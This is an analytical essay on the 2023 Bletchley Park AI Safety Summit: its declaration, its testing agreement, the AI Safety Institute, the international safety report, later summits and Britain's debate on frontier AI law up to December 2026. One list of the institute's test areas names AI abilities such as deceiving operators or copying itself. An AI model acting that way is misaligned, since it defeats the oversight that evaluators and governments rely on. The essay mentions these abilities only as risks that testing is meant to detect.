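China was also on the list of participants for the next summit, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In October 2024, when the new foreign secretary, David Lammy, visited Beijing, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) described AI safety as one of the few openings for cooperation between the two countries. British and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025. They exchanged views on opportunities and risks and agreed to stay in touch on global governance, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not mention Bletchley or any specific commitment.

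The United States and China have since begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

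These talks came three years after Bletchley, under a different American president, and both governments had their own reasons to hold them, so it would be a mistake to credit the summit. British diplomacy may have made the subject easier to raise, but there is no good evidence that it did.

The talks are more useful for judging what experts predicted in 2023. Drexel thought cooperation unlikely, because American diplomats had found that China used even shared concerns, such as climate change, as bargaining chips. Robert Trager of Oxford University disagreed and pointed to the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Washington and Moscow both backed despite their hostility. The US and China have now agreed to talk about AI while still competing over it, as Trager thought they could. They have not yet published anything comparable to the nuclear treaty, so Drexel's doubts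 about what such talks can achieve still stand.

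## What did the summit achieve, and what has lasted?

The summit had five results: a declaration, a voluntary agreement on testing new models, a British institute to do the testing, a scientific report, and a promise of more summits. None of them placed a legal duty on any company or foreign government. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". The institute and the report have both lasted and grown. The summits have continued too, but safety is no longer their main subject.

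### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries agreed to the declaration, including every member of the G7 as well as China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) names the two dangers on the summit's official agenda, misuse and loss of control. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

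The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", although Sunak had talked about extinction a week earlier. It also does not mention military AI, job losses or the open release of powerful models.

The declaration's commitments are so weak that a government could sign it and change nothing. It sets no deadline, budget or limit on what anyone may build. Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, mostly through bodies that already existed. Each would write its own policies, which could differ according to national circumstances. The signatories said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

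### The agreement on testing

A smaller group met on the second day, made up of ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of the agreement, is more cautious. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders tested frontier models before and after release. They would "plan" to invest in testing, work towards common methods and share results where this was safe. The statement does not require companies to hand over models, specify how long testers should have with them, or set out what happens if testers find something dangerous.

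The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a firmer promise by the companies to support independent testing of their next models. This promise was only partly new, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models in June. Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added, according to *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, a report for TIME by Perrigo (2023). Sunak also did not say whether testers would receive a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or could only send it questions as a customer does.

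Some critics of the summit still thought the agreement worthwhile. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that Amba Kak of AI Now praised the testing commitments but repeated her warning about concentrated power.

### The institute, the report and the promise to meet again

The AI Safety Institute was the most concrete result, because Britain could create it without anyone else's agreement. It grew out of the taskforce that Ian Hogarth had led. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing safety research, and sharing information between governments, companies and researchers. Its tests would cover four areas:

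- help with crime, cyberattacks or weapons
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination and harm to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- abilities that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The institute was there to "minimise surprise", according to its founding paper. It had no power over the companies. Ministers said it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

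The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve that body's summaries line by line, while the experts they nominated to Bengio's panel would only advise him. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for countries with very different policies to support the project.

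The declaration's only statement about further meetings is that the signatories looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Ministers gave more detail in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual" summit within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley.

Participants left the harder questions for later meetings. Some suggested that governments should test models during training. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law.

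### How observers judged the results

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and was the most favourable of the three commentators discussed here. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he accepts that both agreements were thin on detail and calls Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk "silly". But he thinks the summit was a very good idea and, overall, very well executed. He contrasts it with the early internet, which engineers built without planning for people who would abuse it, and for which no government called a comparable meeting in time. At Bletchley, governments at least started talking early, with China present, and created a group of officials who would meet again. Martin thought the word "summit" had raised false hopes of a binding deal, when the event was more of a conference.

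Martin's main reservation was about extreme risks. A decade or two earlier, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday theft and disruption. He feared that too much emphasis on extinction would lead to the same mistake with AI.

Perrigo's headline in TIME called the progress "limited, but meaningful". It was limited because governments did not try to agree on enforceable rules and because the promise of access was vague. Delegates also remained divided over whether developers should release powerful models openly. The argument that the progress was meaningful came largely from people who attended. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture and a prominent voice on existential risk, told Perrigo that policy was not made at such events but that "the groundwork gets laid" there.

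The harshest of the three verdicts came from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Its *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* described the declaration as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" that added nothing to earlier international texts. Its main example was UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states had adopted. The institute argued that Britain had little influence over AI rules and that Joe Biden had pre-empted the summit by signing a detailed executive order two days before it opened. It found the testing agreement more promising, but only if it started working quickly and the companies really cooperated.

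Martin's defence is weakest where he says the alternative to Bletchley was nothing. Biden's order required companies to tell the American government when they were training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results, which is more than Bletchley required of anyone. But the Lowy Institute's comparison with UNESCO is also incomplete. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, so the two leading AI powers did not both back that text, and it covered AI ethics in general rather than the most capable models. The Bletchley declaration was new in these respects, though it required very little.

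TIME's verdict was the best supported at the time. Later events also complicate the contrast between binding and voluntary measures. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, while the British institute, which has no legal powers over companies, is still testing models.

### The institute and the report since 2023

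The testing agreement passed at least part of the Lowy Institute's test. By the end of 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* had listed the launch of both institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

In February 2025, the Labour government renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak's government had promised that the institute would also test for bias and discrimination, so critics of the summit's agenda could fairly fault his successors for narrowing its work.

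Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute now has more than a hundred technical experts. In October 2026 it was testing the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the American government. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that the institute was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* that the institute has found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

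Companies still give the institute access to their models voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, praises the institute's expertise but points out that a company may decide not to show it a model before release or tell it about an incident. It adds that if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the institute cannot make the company act. The 2023 testing agreement left the same gaps.

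Britain originally promised a single report, but Bengio's became a series, the International AI Safety Report. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, with support from more than 30 nations, the European Union and the United Nations, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

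### The later summits

The series continued, although France held its summit about three months late. The subject also changed a lot, as the names of the meetings show.

| Place and date | Name | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment, work, public benefit and governance |
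| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development, access and practical uses |
| Geneva, planned for 2027 | To be held in Switzerland | Still to come |

Of the later summits, the one in Seoul stayed closest to Bletchley. Seven companies had published safety policies just before the 2023 summit, at the British government's request. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for dealing with severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits that each company set for itself. These commitments were more specific than anything companies had agreed to at Bletchley, but they were still voluntary.

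In Paris the hosts put much more emphasis on investment and opportunity. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain had persuaded both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley declaration in 2023. This time China, India and dozens of other countries signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

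At New Delhi, India concentrated on what AI could do for poorer countries. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven working themes.

In 2023, CSIS had already anticipated that later hosts might change the agenda. Britain had chosen one that suited its own goals, and they would be free to do the same. France was funding its own AI companies and favoured open-source models, so it had little reason to repeat a programme about the dangers of frontier AI. The summits had no permanent secretariat or fixed agenda, so they were always likely to change with their hosts. The wider agenda gave critics of Bletchley some of what they had asked for, but it left governments without a regular summit devoted mainly to the risks Sunak had wanted them to discuss.

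### Has Britain passed a law on frontier AI?

Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not passed any. The Commons committee said in November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The country has acted faster on some near-term harms. Narayan said in his October speech that he had banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

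Ministers have sent mixed signals about going further. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. In an openDemocracy article, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law to protect essential services, to deal with AI risks, including loss of control.

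Within days the government had proposed a new clause for that bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a comment piece for UnHerd, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a clause has no force until Parliament passes the bill.

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. According to Constantin, Reynolds argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that a legal duty to test models before release might lead companies to withhold their best models from Britain. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could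 lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

A power to inspect companies is different from a duty to submit every new model for testing, so Reynolds's position does not strictly contradict the proposed clause. But his worry about losing access would apply to both.

That worry is reasonable, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and Britain is a much smaller market than the European Union. It also shows the weakness of the voluntary system, because the ability to withdraw their cooperation gives companies influence over British law. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Martin had made a related point in 2023, noting that the European Union had already made American technology companies follow rules they disliked.

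The committee wants new laws on access to models, incident reporting and powers to stop a dangerous release. It agrees with Reynolds that Britain also needs other countries to act. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.
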